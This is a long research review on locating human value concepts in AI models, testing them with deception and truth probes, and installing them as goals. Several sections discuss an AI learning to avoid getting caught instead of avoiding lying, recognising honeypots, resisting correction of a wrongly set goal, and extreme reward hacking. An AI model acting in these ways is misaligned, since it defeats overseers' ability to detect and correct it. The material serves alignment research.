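A standard vision network can mistake one object for another after a change to the image too small for a person to notice. Researchers call images altered this way adversarial examples and describe a network that resists them as robust. Robustness matters if a concept serves as an AI's goal, because an AI searching for plans that score well may find the equivalent of an adversarial example.

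In a 2022 study cited in *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?* (2024), Dapello, Kar and colleagues made vision models more like the macaque inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. This improved the models' robustness and their agreement with human behaviour. It is the most direct evidence that brain-like representations make models harder to fool.

But researchers can also make a network robust without brain data, by training it on adversarial examples. *Adversarially trained neural representations* (2022) argues that such networks may already be as robust as the corresponding parts of the brain. Robustness also doesn't ensure human-like concepts, as the title of a November 2026 paper states: *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. Nor does better visual performance automatically bring a network closer to the brain. *Performance-optimized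 deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) found that the networks with the best performance were becoming poorer models of the same cortical area.

An AI could therefore become hard to fool about objects and still sort them differently from people. All this work concerns only what is in a picture. A system that never mistakes a doctor for a patient could still misjudge whether the patient gave consent.

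### Predicting feelings from pictures

Emotional response is closer to value than object recognition is. Conwell, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *The perceptual primacy of feeling*, tested 180 vision models on pictures that people had rated for pleasantness, excitement and beauty. Most of the models had learned only from images, with no training on emotion. For each layer of each model, the researchers fitted a linear map from the activations to each picture's average rating, then tested it on pictures left out of the fitting.

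People's averages contain some noise, so the researchers divided the squared correlation by the most that the noise would allow:

$$\frac{r(\text{predicted}, \text{actual})^2}{r_{\text{split}}^2},$$

where $r_{\text{split}}$ measures how well the average rating from one half of the people predicts the average from the other half. For the typical object-recognition model, the correlation for pleasantness was 0.66 and $r_{\text{split}}$ was 0.99, which gives about 45 percent of the explainable variation. The figures were 51 percent for excitement and 57 percent for beauty on the same pictures. The best purely visual model averaged 73 percent across all the ratings.

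Every trained model did better than an untrained copy of itself. The deepest layers did best, and models trained without category labels did as well as those trained with them. So a model trained on camera images can apparently learn much of what it needs to predict whether a scene will please people, without ever having felt anything.

But pleasantness was the weakest of the three. The typical model predicted the group's average excitement ratings better than 78 percent of individual people did, but for pleasantness it did better than only 17 percent. The linear maps also depended on human ratings, so the study tested how well people can read a perceptual model once they have labels. And a pleasant picture may show a bad situation, such as a cheerful dinner that a swindler paid for. GPT-4 ranked words by pleasantness almost exactly as people do, so pleasantness doesn't clearly favour perception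 over text.

### Human-like similarities and the learning of values

Even if perception doesn't supply values, it might supply a sense of which situations are alike, which would make values easier to teach. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) gives the example of a household robot that is penalized for stealing candy. Its owner would like it to conclude that other thefts are bad too, without having to try them.

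Their agents predict the score of a new action from its similarity to actions they have already tried. With one known action, the simplest version of the rule is

$$\text{predicted score} = \text{similarity} \times \text{known score}.$$

If stealing candy scored −1 and the agent considers stealing a car 0.8 similar, it predicts a score of −0.8 and doesn't steal the car. If it considers them only 0.1 similar, it predicts −0.1 and may well steal the car to find out the actual score.

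The experiment used 50 written descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. People rated the actions on ten scales, including morality, honesty and fairness, and judged how similar the actions were to one another. Each agent got its similarities from a different language model and learned from feedback on 25 of the actions. Agents whose similarities were closer to human ones chose fewer immoral actions while learning and generally did better on the 25 actions they hadn't seen, and the similarities between old and new actions mattered most.

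Two results make it unlikely that human-like similarities help with everything. Human-like similarities didn't significantly improve predictions of how difficult unseen actions were, which depends more on the individual. They also weren't the best when the researchers rewarded the agents for the length of the description.

This is relevant to brain-like AI because a value function also has to generalise from a limited number of rewards, and it can only do so using the similarities in its world model. But every agent in the study got its similarities from a model of text. If anything, the study shows that text can supply a useful human-like arrangement of moral situations. A perceptual learner might supply a better one, but Wynn and colleagues didn't test any. The actions tested all came from one category of moral examples, and the raters were English speakers in the United States.

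### Whether anyone can vary dignity alone

The clearest successes in learning concepts through perception and action involve faces, joints and blocks. In *Causal Curiosity* (2020), agents that chose their own experiments learned to separate the mass, size and shape of blocks. It is hard to think of a similar experiment that would isolate dignity. A nurse who draws a curtain around a patient's bed protects the patient's dignity, but also changes the light, the noise and perhaps how safe the patient feels.

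Researchers acknowledge that relying on interventions is difficult. *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions* (2023) notes that anyone who can intervene on every hidden factor must already know something about all of them. According to *Causal Triplet* (2023), changes that leave everything else untouched are largely absent from nature and only partly possible for a robot. Cohen (2022), in *Towards a Grounded Theory of Causation for Embodied AI*, points out that the usual theories of causation don't specify which physical actions count as interventions.

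But the newer theorems don't require an action that changes dignity alone. Drawing a curtain changes dignity and light, asking permission changes dignity and delay, and using someone's proper title changes dignity and formality. A learner that compared many such actions might work out what they had in common. *Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions* (2024) proves that interventions on several unknown factors at once can be as informative as interventions on one factor at a time, provided that the factors combine linearly to produce the observations. *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) describes BISCUIT, a method that requires only that the agent interact with each factor in a distinct pattern. Honesty may be easier still, because an agent can say the same sentence when it is true and when it is false.

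A more serious problem is that people can hide what matters. A patient who smiles through a humiliation, for example, hides part of their mental state. Liu and colleagues assume that observations reveal the whole state. When they removed parts of the observations in a simulation, the match with the true factors fell from 0.96 to 0.53. Text has an advantage over camera footage here, since novels and diaries often state what someone is thinking.

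Dignity may also be a judgment that people make about several factors, such as consent, privacy and rank, rather than a factor itself, and different cultures may weigh these factors differently. A learner could then identify every factor perfectly and still have no node for dignity, just as the network that stored health and companionship had no node for overall wellbeing. Someone would have to teach it how to combine the factors, which should take fewer examples if they are already separate. *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (2025) provides methods for matching learned factors to human concepts from only a few labels. So for a value like dignity, the main benefit of action may be to reduce the number of labels needed.

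Finally, the most informative experiments on people are often ones nobody should permit. A learner could find out a lot about humiliation by humiliating people in various ways, and about trust by betraying it. Its designers would presumably forbid this, so its actions would vary least in the situations where its concept of harm matters most. The result of Zhang and colleagues implies that its predictions about untried actions could be furthest off in those same situations. It could instead learn about cruelty by watching other people or by reading.

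## Checking that the concept found is the one intended

A node or direction that is active in every example of flourishing and inactive in all the other examples may still represent a neighbouring concept that fits the same examples. This is probably the most likely error in the whole search. More examples of the same kind won't reveal it, so the researcher needs cases where one of the two concepts applies and the other doesn't.

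### The words and the thing

Byrnes raises this problem with his own video proposal in a 2023 post, *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*. The activity that appears when a character says "human flourishing" might represent flourishing, but it might also represent a person saying those words, or a person saying them in a YouTube video. Byrnes would study when the candidate concept is active and what it connects to before anyone makes it a goal.

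Four kinds of clip are enough for a first test of when it is active. In one, a narrator says "human flourishing" over pictures of old friends building a boat. In another, the narrator says it over an empty car park. The other two have the same pictures without the words. Suppose the candidate's average activity comes out as follows:

| | Words spoken | No words |
|---|---|---|
| Scene of flourishing | 0.9 | 0.2 |
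| Other scene | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The effect of the words is the average difference between the columns, and the effect of the scene is the average difference between the rows:

$$\text{words} = \frac{(0.9-0.2)+(0.8-0.1)}{2} = 0.70, \qquad \text{scene} = \frac{(0.9-0.8)+(0.2-0.1)}{2} = 0.10.$$

The candidate responds mostly to the words. A researcher who compared only the narrated boat with the silent car park would have seen activity rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and thought the search had succeeded.

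The averages can also mislead. If the four numbers were 0.9 when the words and the scene appear together and 0.1 in the other three cases, both effects would be 0.40. But that candidate would respond strongly only when somebody applies the words to a fitting scene, so it would miss a happy household where nobody discusses flourishing.

Checking that the concept found isn't about the speaker or the video requires more kinds of examples. The words can appear in print instead of speech, and the AI can watch a scene through its own camera instead of on YouTube. Four yes-or-no factors give 16 combinations. Byrnes thinks it is particularly important for the AI to learn that the real world is real and YouTube videos are not. An AI that doesn't make this distinction might count a film of happy people as happy people. Byrnes adds that learning it might require some training in a robot body, which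 could put a careful developer at a disadvantage.

Perception makes it easier to check that the concept found is the one intended, because a camera can record flourishing without words. A text can also leave out the words that would give the concept away, as the Tylenol test on Claude did by changing only the dose.

### Mention, assertion and role-play

The same sentence can have many roles in the text a language model processes. "The Moon landing was a hoax" may be an example in a logic textbook, a sincere claim, or a line the model produces while playing a conspiracy theorist. A probe meant to detect truth could therefore track what the current speaker believes instead.

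*Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier critics' worry that truth probes might pick up common opinion, or the opinion of someone in the text. It also describes an experiment by Zhu and colleagues in which linear probes could read both what a story's main character believed and what was actually true. Apparently a model can keep track of both, and the training examples determine which one a probe finds. A further problem is that the probes' readings often changed in Schouten and colleagues' own tests when an unrelated sentence, or even random characters, came before the statement.

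von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, ran the most thorough test of these confusions. Three models answered yes-or-no questions, once as an ordinary assistant and once as one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The researchers counted an answer as false if it contradicted what the ordinary assistant consistently said. They then measured how often a probe ranked a random truthful answer above a random false one, where guessing gives 0.5.

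Most earlier probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94. But the false answers always followed instructions to play a character and the truthful ones never did, so a probe could score well just by detecting the instructions. When the researchers placed truthful and false answers after the same character instructions, several probes scored much lower.

The team tested what the probes had been tracking by building examples in which truth conflicts with a related concept. In one set, the model has to work out 7 + 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The answer "(13)" is correct but breaks the formatting rule, while "[11]" is wrong but follows it. In another set, earlier examples in the prompt make the false answer more likely. The results below are for Llama 3.3 70B.

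| What the probe learned from | Separate instructions | Same character instructions | Truth against likelihood | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple true and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Orders to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Truthful and false replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
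| Simple statements, plus orders to answer falsely | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the last column, the first four probes nearly always gave the higher score to the obedient wrong answer. Models usually obey when they tell the truth, so ordinary training examples don't train a probe to distinguish obedience from truthfulness.

The last row shows von Klinski and colleagues' own probe, which differs from the first mainly in having extra training examples where the instructions demand a false answer. Its perfect scores against likelihood and obedience are expected, because truth conflicts with both in those examples. The 0.98 under shared character instructions is better evidence, since the probe's training included no characters. Fixing the probe took little work once the researchers knew which neighbouring concept to separate from truth.

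Researchers may not know all the neighbouring concepts, though. On another model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on every test against a single neighbouring concept, but scored 0.17 when both answers followed the same character instructions. Something other than the tested neighbours caused the low score, and nobody has identified it.

This makes it harder to interpret studies that use a truth probe to find out what a model "believes" in character. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical figures. The probe's scores for falsehoods that the figure would have believed moved only 5 percent of the way from its typical false score to its typical true score. In tests of emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly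 in general, scores for falsehoods about historical atrocities moved 28 percent of the way. Playing a part and a change of outlook therefore seem to differ inside the model. But Sturgeon and colleagues grant that their probe may track coherence or likelihood, and a similar truth probe in von Klinski and colleagues' tests scored only 0.61 under shared character instructions.

### A good deed, a good sentence and a good watch

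Other neighbouring concepts are close because people use one word for both. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) asked in *Value Entanglement* whether language models keep moral goodness separate from correct grammar and high price. They wrote 17 sentences about actions ranging from very bad to very good, then made four versions of each with more and more grammatical mistakes. People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05, while the correlation in Qwen2.5 7B's ratings was 0.46. On a scale from −10 to 10, the model rated the grammar of a flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop at −3.77.

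Qwen's moral ratings were sound, correlating at 0.97 with people's moral ratings and hardly at all with grammar, but morality distorted its grammar ratings. Cho and colleagues had already reported this effect in a 2025 workshop paper. The newer version found it in a range of open models with up to 72 billion parameters, but not in the closed commercial models. The correlation between grammar ratings and morality was still 0.40 when the researchers matched the sentences for predictability, so the fact that bad deeds and bad grammar are both unusual in text doesn't seem to fully explain it.

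The results for price look more dramatic but are hard to interpret. The researchers added an object to each scene, such as a cheap or expensive watch on a nurse's wrist during a kidney donation. Qwen's ratings of economic value correlated at 0.73 with morality and only 0.30 with the logarithm of the object's price. But the prompt asked for the economic value of each sentence, so Qwen may have been rating the kidney donation instead of the watch. The study also has no human ratings of economic value to compare with Qwen's.

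Cho and colleagues then tried to repair the ratings by removing the moral direction. Ordinary removal sets the activations' component along a direction $v$ to zero. This didn't work reliably, so they subtracted the component twice:

$$h' = h - 2(v \cdot h)\,v.$$

With $v = (1, 0)$, single removal turns (3, 1) into (0, 1), and double removal turns it into (−3, 1), which reverses the component along $v$. At the best layer, this reversal raised the correlation between Qwen's economic ratings and actual prices from 0.20 to 0.55. It also improved the grammar ratings when applied to middle layers, and it left ratings of unrelated things, such as the size of animals, about the same.

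It is a little puzzling that a reversal helped. If a grammar rating were true grammaticality plus some morality, $g + km$, then reversing the moral part would give $g - km$, which is just as far from $g$. Perhaps later layers restore some of the moral information, and the reversed part cancels it. Either way, the experiment is good evidence that moral information affects the other ratings, but weaker evidence that the moral concept occupies one direction that a researcher can cleanly remove.

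The researchers found the same overlap in models without assistant training, and suspect it comes from the many uses of the word "good". A learner that relied less on words might avoid that, but a brain-like AI's value function can cause a different confusion. It gives each thing a single score, and Byrnes thinks even the concept of the moon could get a high one. Activity that seems to represent kindness might therefore represent whatever the AI likes. Because the score is a separate number, researchers can record it and look for scenes that differ in kindness but score equally. They could then check whether the candidate activity still differs between them.

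### Someone deceives, and I deceive

Byrnes's first-person problem also arises because neighbouring concepts fit the same examples. Every video of Alice deceiving Bob fits "someone deceives someone" and "another person deceives someone" equally well, because the AI itself is never the deceiver.

Suppose the AI's world model has a node for each of these concepts, and a simple additive predictor learns to recognise deception from labelled video. Both nodes are active in the same clips, so training may give each a weight of 0.5, for a total of 1. If the AI later deceives its operator, only the first node is active and the predictor outputs 0.5. Tests on new videos would not reveal this weakness, because the predictor would get perfect results on them.

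The mistake is dangerous if the concept becomes a goal. Byrnes would be pleased if an AI disliked being deceptive itself, but he would want to shut down one that disliked it when *people* are deceptive, because it might try to stop them. He doesn't expect an AI that dislikes Alice's deception to reason its way to disliking its own. He points out that he can take the viewpoint of a spider that wants to eat a fly without wanting to eat flies himself.

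Confessions, diaries and novels contain plenty of first-person deception, but the "I" in them is the writer, not the model. Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude represents the present speaker's emotion separately from the other speaker's. This is a start, but distinguishing speakers by whose turn it is doesn't require identifying which one is the model.

Some impressive results in detecting deception come from probing a model while it reads about another system's conduct. In *AgentDecept* (2026), probes on the model GLM-4.7-Flash picked out falsification in records of tasks that Google's Gemini carried out, with a ranking score of 0.979. A probe like that could make a useful alarm, but the result doesn't show whether GLM represents its own lies in the same way.

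Testing a deception detector on a model's own lies requires knowing when the model is lying. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) discusses a simulation in which a model trades shares on an inside tip and then reports to its boss. If the model denies having had the tip, it may be trying to deceive the boss, or it may think the user wants it to play a dishonest trader, in which case it isn't deceiving anyone. *Telling FIBS* (2026) gets more reliable labels. It asks the model a factual question in a neutral setting, keeps the question only if the model gives the same answer ten times out of ten, and then uses a hint to push the model into a different answer.

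Action should help more than text or video. A brain-like AI has to predict the consequences of what it does, so its world model needs some way to tell its own actions from those of others. Its designers could also let it play bargaining games in which the software records every hidden card, so they could label its bluffs. It would still be unclear whether the AI represents a bluff in a game the same way as a lie to its operator.

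### Misleading, and getting caught

Labelling the AI's own actions introduces another nearby concept that a readout could find instead of the intended one. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, Byrnes (2025) argues that a penalty for lying is the same for the system being trained as a penalty for getting caught lying. His argument is about motives, but it also applies to readouts.

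Suppose an AI takes 1,000 actions, 100 of which mislead someone. Reviewers notice 90 of these and label the other 10 honest. The intended concept, "misleading", matches 990 of the labels, while "caught misleading" matches all 1,000. More labels of this kind would make the wrong concept look better. If reviewers labelled another 1,000 actions equally well, "misleading" would have about 20 mismatches and "caught misleading" would still have none.

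One remedy is a honeypot, a tempting situation that researchers set up and secretly watch. Byrnes doubts that punishing an AI in honeypots would make it dislike breaking rules. He argues that a prisoner who has been punished for several failed escapes will still leave if the guards are dead and the gate is open, because the punishments taught him which escapes fail. Similarly, an AI would have one concept for breaking rules and getting away with it and another for getting caught, and punishing it in a honeypot would only move some actions from the first concept to the second.

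Honeypots look more promising for finding the concept than for changing the motive. Researchers can record the AI's activity as it acts, before it learns that anyone was watching. At that moment it presumably expects to succeed, so getting caught can't be what the examples have in common. But they might share an expectation of secrecy. Another two-by-two test could check this, with bluffs the AI knows will come to light and harmless things it does in secret. All of this depends on the AI not recognising honeypots, and Byrnes expects very powerful AIs to recognise them.

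Text is the best source of examples of deception between other people. A novelist can tell readers that Alice lied and nobody found out. On film, a successful lie may look exactly like the truth unless the camera also recorded what really happened.

"Misleading" may not be a single concept inside a model either, so a search that finds only outright falsehood may have found only one of several kinds. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that the best all-purpose deception probe improved detection by 0.032 on the same 0-to-1 ranking score, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. They chose these probes after seeing the results, which inflates the second figure, but tests on synthetic data suggest that the gain is achievable when the type is known in advance.

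### An order for the checks

The cheapest checks should come first, because they eliminate most of the wrong candidates.

| Check | Language models today | Perceptual and game-playing networks today |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast sets | Anyone can write them | Simulators can supply objects and physics, but social scenes need actors or generated video |
| New contexts | Other kinds of text, other languages, other speakers | Recordings from other children, other robot bodies |
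| Steering | Routine | Possible in game players such as the Sokoban network, while purely visual models have no conduct to change |
| Removal | Routine, with the complications that Cho and colleagues met | Possible in any network whose activations researchers can edit |
| Connections to other concepts | Mostly angles between directions | Mostly distances between categories such as cats and aeroplanes |

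In contrast sets, such as the two-by-two test, the researcher lists neighbouring concepts that also fit the original examples and builds cases that separate each one from the intended concept. The Deep Value Benchmark (2025), by Ceren Budak and colleagues, applies the same principle. It teaches a language model from preferences that deliberately pair a deep value, such as a moral principle, with a superficial feature, then tests which of the two the model learned. The method's weakness is that the researcher's list may be incomplete, as the unexplained failure on Gemma 4 shows.

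Testing in new contexts can reveal similar concepts that nobody thought to list and that could be mistaken for the intended one. It also shows whether a probe that ranks examples well is accurate enough to use. The falsification probe in *AgentDecept* had a nearly perfect ranking score, but it caught only 57 percent of the falsified records when its threshold was set to flag 2 percent of neutral turns, and 19 percent when the threshold was set to flag 1 percent.

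The next step is to steer the system on a task where nobody mentions the subject, such as drawing up a hospital's night rota. Strengthening the right concept should produce a rota that is kinder to patients and staff, while strengthening a candidate that stands only for the phrase "human flourishing" should have little effect on the rota. Checking whether a language model talks about flourishing is a weaker test, because strengthening the phrase will also make it do that.

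Removing the candidate tests whether the behaviour depends on it. If the model still plans an equally humane rota, it either relied on something else or has a second copy of the concept. Removal should also not affect unrelated abilities, which is why Cho and colleagues tested knowledge of animal sizes.

Checking a candidate's connections comes last because the researcher must already have identified other concepts. A candidate with strong links to microphones, subtitles and lecturers probably represents the phrase itself, while one with links to health, friendship and a night's sleep is more likely to be the intended concept. This check would be unusually direct in a world model like the one in Byrnes's thought experiment, which lists every link and its strength. Real networks have no such list, and a researcher would first have to work out which nodes stand for microphones and which for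 sleep.

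## Making the concept a goal and keeping hold of it as the system learns

Once a candidate concept has passed its checks, designers still have to make it one of the system's goals. A brain-like AI may have its clearest advantage here, because its value function is a separate part that designers can edit. Byrnes described such an edit in 2023 in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*. He said he had no strong reason to believe the plan would fail, but he didn't claim that it would work.

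### How someone comes to love the moon

Byrnes starts with the example of a teenager whose greatest hero announces that the moon is the best thing there is. The teenager may start collecting moon-themed trading cards, spend evenings looking at the sky and volunteer for a trip to the moon. On Byrnes's account, only the valence of the concept "moon" had to change for everything involving the moon to become more attractive.

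In his simplified model, a thought is made up of concepts, and its valence is roughly a weighted average of theirs:

$$V(\text{thought}) = \sum_i w_i v_i,$$

where $v_i$ is the valence of concept $i$ and $w_i$ is its share of the thought, with the shares adding up to 1. Suppose the thought of a moon poster is half about the moon and half about posters and white circles. If the moon's valence rises from 0 to 10 and the others stay at 0, the valence of the poster rises from 0 to 5.

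The average doesn't explain why the teenager would oppose a villain who plans to blow up the moon, since the thought of that plan also contains the moon. Byrnes suggests that the thought has two steps, first with the moon and then without it, and that the brain responds to the change, so a drop from 10 to 0 would register as −10. He is still unsure about the details.

Byrnes admits that it makes little sense to call the moon itself good, as opposed to an action or a state of affairs. He thinks people do it anyway because the brain's learning algorithm assigns valence to every kind of concept. Someone who noticed that loving the moon is silly could reflect on it, but those reflections would be thoughts with their own valences, so a high enough valence for the moon would influence the conclusion.

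### Giving flourishing a high valence

For an AI, the designers would find the activity that represents human flourishing and set its valence very high. They might also set every other valence to zero. Suppose they do both, and flourishing has a valence of 10. The thought of recharging the battery alone scores 0, but the thought of recharging to keep helping people flourish, with a weight of 0.3 on flourishing, scores 3. The AI could still decide to recharge, but it would have to work out the connection to flourishing every time, which Byrnes thinks is unrealistic for any AI that isn't omniscient.

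He therefore suggests letting the old valences decay gradually while useful habits acquire new ones. The textbook learning rule, $\delta = r + \gamma V(\text{next}) - V(\text{now})$, shows how this could work. Suppose that keeping a to-do list reliably leads to flourishing, which has a valence of 10, while the list starts at 0, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and there is no other reward. The first error is 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. If the value function corrects half of each error, the list's valence rises to 4.5, then to 6.75, and approaches 9. A habit that is useful only for keeping the list would approach 8.1, so each means would keep a lower valence than its end, as Byrnes hopes.

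However, the same rule would weaken the inserted goal. If flourishing occurs and is followed by no reward and a neutral thought, the surprise is −10, and a single update cuts flourishing's valence to 5. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes therefore adds a patch to the learning algorithm that keeps the inserted goal from fading and stops any other desire from becoming comparably strong. The AI could still acquire new, weaker desires.

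Such a limit wouldn't make the AI choose flourishing every time. Suppose flourishing has a valence of 10 and no other concept can have a valence above 5. A plan that is 60 percent about flourishing and otherwise neutral scores 6, which beats any plan made up entirely of other desires. But a plan that is only 10 percent about flourishing and otherwise neutral scores 1, so the AI would choose a habit that scores 5 instead. Byrnes also worries that the AI might reflect on the meaning of life and choose the habits over flourishing, since nothing in its code distinguishes means from ends.

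He is less worried that the AI would deliberately convince itself that "flourishing" means hydrogen. That would take a plan, and the AI's current value function, which still favors flourishing in the original sense, would give the plan a low score.

This gives the AI a reason to protect its goal, much as Byrnes avoids cigarettes because he doesn't want to start craving them. But an AI with the wrong goal would have the same reason. If the designers had attached the high valence to the phrase "human flourishing" instead of to flourishing itself, the AI might resist their attempts to correct the mistake. The designers should therefore check the concept before they make the edit.

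The edit also has to come after the AI has learned what flourishing is but before it is able and willing to undermine its designers. Byrnes hopes there will be a gap between the two, and suggests keeping the AI confined or having it learn only by observation at first. The OLMo language models learned crude moral distinctions within their first 5,000 training steps, which gives some reason to expect such a gap in systems that learn from text. There is no comparable measurement for a brain-like learner.

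### Retargeting a search

John Wentworth proposed a similar plan in 2022 for systems whose designers haven't built in a value function. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* assumes that his natural abstraction hypothesis is true, which implies that the AI will have concepts people can recognise. It also assumes that training produces a general-purpose search process inside the AI, which can be given different goals and look for ways to achieve them. Researchers would find the concept they want and the search process, then set the concept as the search process's goal.

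If this worked, researchers would set the AI's goal directly and wouldn't have to worry about whether training had instilled the intended one, though they would still have to choose a good goal. Wentworth thinks they would probably have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, before a bad goal could take hold. He also expects that specifying the goal would be more like writing in the AI's internal language than picking a ready-made concept. He did not consider the method robust enough to try on a superintelligence.

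Commenters mostly attacked the second assumption. One pointed out that a model limited to $10^{15}$ operations can't consider $10^{100}$ plans. It might compare ten, in which case the result depends mainly on how it came up with those ten. Another said that the chess program Stockfish uses shortcuts to judge whether a move is likely to win, and that these would be of little use if someone changed its goal to having as many pawns as possible.

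Wentworth replied that many good shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance to the destination is a useful guide wherever the destination is. He also pointed out that people can take on almost any task. Over a couple of years, one man's job included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. This is good evidence that one mind can pursue many different goals. But an employee takes on these tasks for his own reasons, such as wanting to keep his job, and retargeting would have to replace those reasons too.

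Brain-like AI largely satisfies the second assumption by design. Byrnes expects beliefs and desires to be separate learned structures, whereas Wentworth expects training to produce one structure that contains both. But the objection about the ten plans still applies. A value function can only score the thoughts the AI has, and an AI that has spent its training pursuing other rewards may seldom think of good ways to help people. The edit would immediately change which thoughts score highest, but the AI would take longer to develop new habits of thought.

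### Goals stated in words

Seth Herd, a colleague of Byrnes, calls both plans "goals selected from learned knowledge". The system learns concepts by any method, and its developers then choose one as its goal. In ordinary reinforcement learning, they instead try to create the goal by rewarding examples of it. Herd illustrates the difference by imagining teaching an alien about kindness. An alien that only sees examples may learn a related but wrong idea, such as condescending charity. A teacher who could read the alien's mind could say "that!" whenever it thought of kindness.

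Herd's third example is a language-model agent, a program that repeatedly calls a language model to plan and act. Its designers write the goal in ordinary words, which the program includes in its instructions to the model. To keep a run from going wrong, Herd suggests having fresh copies of the model review the agent's plans.

A written goal is easy to read and change, and it doesn't drift. It can also include conditions and exceptions, whereas Byrnes thinks his plan needs a goal that the AI represents as a single concept. But a written goal affects what the model does only because the model tends to follow it, and that tendency is somewhere in the weights, mixed in with everything else the model has learned. Herd also notes that a model's written reasoning may not accurately reflect what led to its decision.

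Steering a language model adds a concept to every thought, whereas giving the concept valence makes the system prefer thoughts that already contain it. Suppose one plan activates the direction for flourishing at 0.1 and another at 0.7. Steering that adds 2 to both gives 2.1 and 2.7, so they still differ by 0.6. A value function that gives flourishing a valence of 10 scores the plans 1 and 7, so the system prefers the second.

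In a real network, later layers may respond to steering in more complicated ways. Sofroniew and colleagues did change which activities Claude preferred by adding the "blissful" direction while it processed an activity. But the most likely explanation is that Claude already preferred blissful activities and the intervention made that activity seem more blissful, rather than making Claude care more about bliss.

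Developers can also train a language model to favour flourishing, which is roughly what they do when they train it on people's ratings. Such training may change billions of weights slightly, and no one can point to the ones that contain the goal. Developers could instead keep a separate value network and use it to choose among plans the model drafts. That would give them a place to edit the goal, but it would also make the system more like Byrnes's design and bring back the problem of where the ten plans come from.

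### 432,000 edits a day

Byrnes supposes that a brain-like AI running at human speed would edit its world model about five times a second, or 432,000 times a day. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), Byrnes wrote that publicly available language models could accumulate knowledge only through training or within a context window, the limited stretch of text a model can process at once. A language model's weights usually stay fixed once its developer releases it, so a direction found in the released model keeps the same coordinates. Even with the weights fixed, readings along that direction may vary with the surrounding text, as Schouten and colleagues found when they put unrelated sentences before a statement.

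The number of edits doesn't reveal how quickly a concept would drift, because most edits would be about other things, such as tires and hubcaps. Suppose the value function responds to the direction that represented flourishing on the day of the edit, and each relevant change to the world model turns the concept's direction by a small angle $\epsilon$, randomly. After $n$ such changes, the average cosine between the old direction and the new one is

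$$(\cos\epsilon)^n \approx e^{-n\epsilon^2/2},$$

with the angle in radians. Take an angle of a tenth of a degree. If every edit affected flourishing, the cosine would fall to about 0.52 in a single day. If one edit in a thousand did, it would still be about 0.79 after a year.

In these figures, the rate of drift depends heavily on how much of the AI's learning affects the concept, and there is no brain-like AI on which to measure that. The figures aren't forecasts, because the angle is invented and real learning isn't random.

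The designers could update the link between the concept and its valence as the concept moves. Byrnes suggests the AI might have to go back to labelled videos from time to time. In the example, keeping the cosine above 0.9 would require new labels about every four hours if every edit mattered, but only about every five months if one in a thousand did.

Otherwise, the designers must either freeze the value function or let it keep learning from reward. If they freeze it, it will go on responding to the old pattern of activity, even if that pattern has come to mean something else. If they let it keep learning, the AI will gradually come to want whatever the reward function rewards, including things it rewards by mistake. For example, an AI rewarded for positive feedback might learn to get it by kidnapping people's families. Byrnes treats these as two ends of a spectrum, from updating desires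 too little to updating them too much. Fresh labels offer a middle course as long as people can still tell which cases should get them.

### What further training does to a language model's concepts

The 2026 studies of moral foundations suggest that a language model's moral concepts broadly survive further training, although some details change. Yu and colleagues could steer moral ratings in both base models and assistants, but in one Llama model, assistant training corrected most of the layers where moral readings had been reversed. Anyone who had set an alarm on one of those layers before this training would have needed to recheck it afterward.

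The moral directions that Reblitz-Richardson tracked diverged only slowly after early pretraining, and Li and colleagues found much the same moral structure before and after safety training. These findings are encouraging for someone who can search each new version of a model again. But a goal attached to an old direction requires that direction to pick out the right concept in the new version, and comparing probes fitted separately to each version doesn't show whether it does. The three studies also don't separate the effects of reinforcement learning from those of other training, which matters because a brain-like AI would learn by reinforcement all the time.

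Even a concept that survives may lose its influence on behaviour. A model with emergent misalignment, for example, presumably still has a concept of harm but does less to avoid harm.

Language models are easier to search again. When a developer releases a new version, a researcher can reuse the texts from the last search and may have new directions the same day. But this advantage depends on the model changing only between versions. A language model that updated its weights while it worked would pose much the same problem as a brain-like AI, though it would still be easier to label.

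### When flourishing comes apart

A concept can also fail without drift, when the AI meets cases unlike any it learned from. Byrnes describes the AI's concept of flourishing as a bundle of associations, perhaps with healthy bodies, friends, shared meals and laughter. These mostly occur together in familiar cases but may not in unfamiliar ones, where the AI then faces the problem of concept extrapolation.

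Suppose flourishing has a valence of 10. When the designers make their edit, good human lives activate the concept at 0.9 and computer games about happy people activate it at 0.1, so the two score 9 and 1. Much later, people live in ways nobody foresaw, perhaps with computers connected to their brains, and the games have become far more lifelike. The concept now activates at 0.2 for the real lives and 0.6 for the games, so a plan to replace the people with the games scores 6, while a plan to support them scores only 2.

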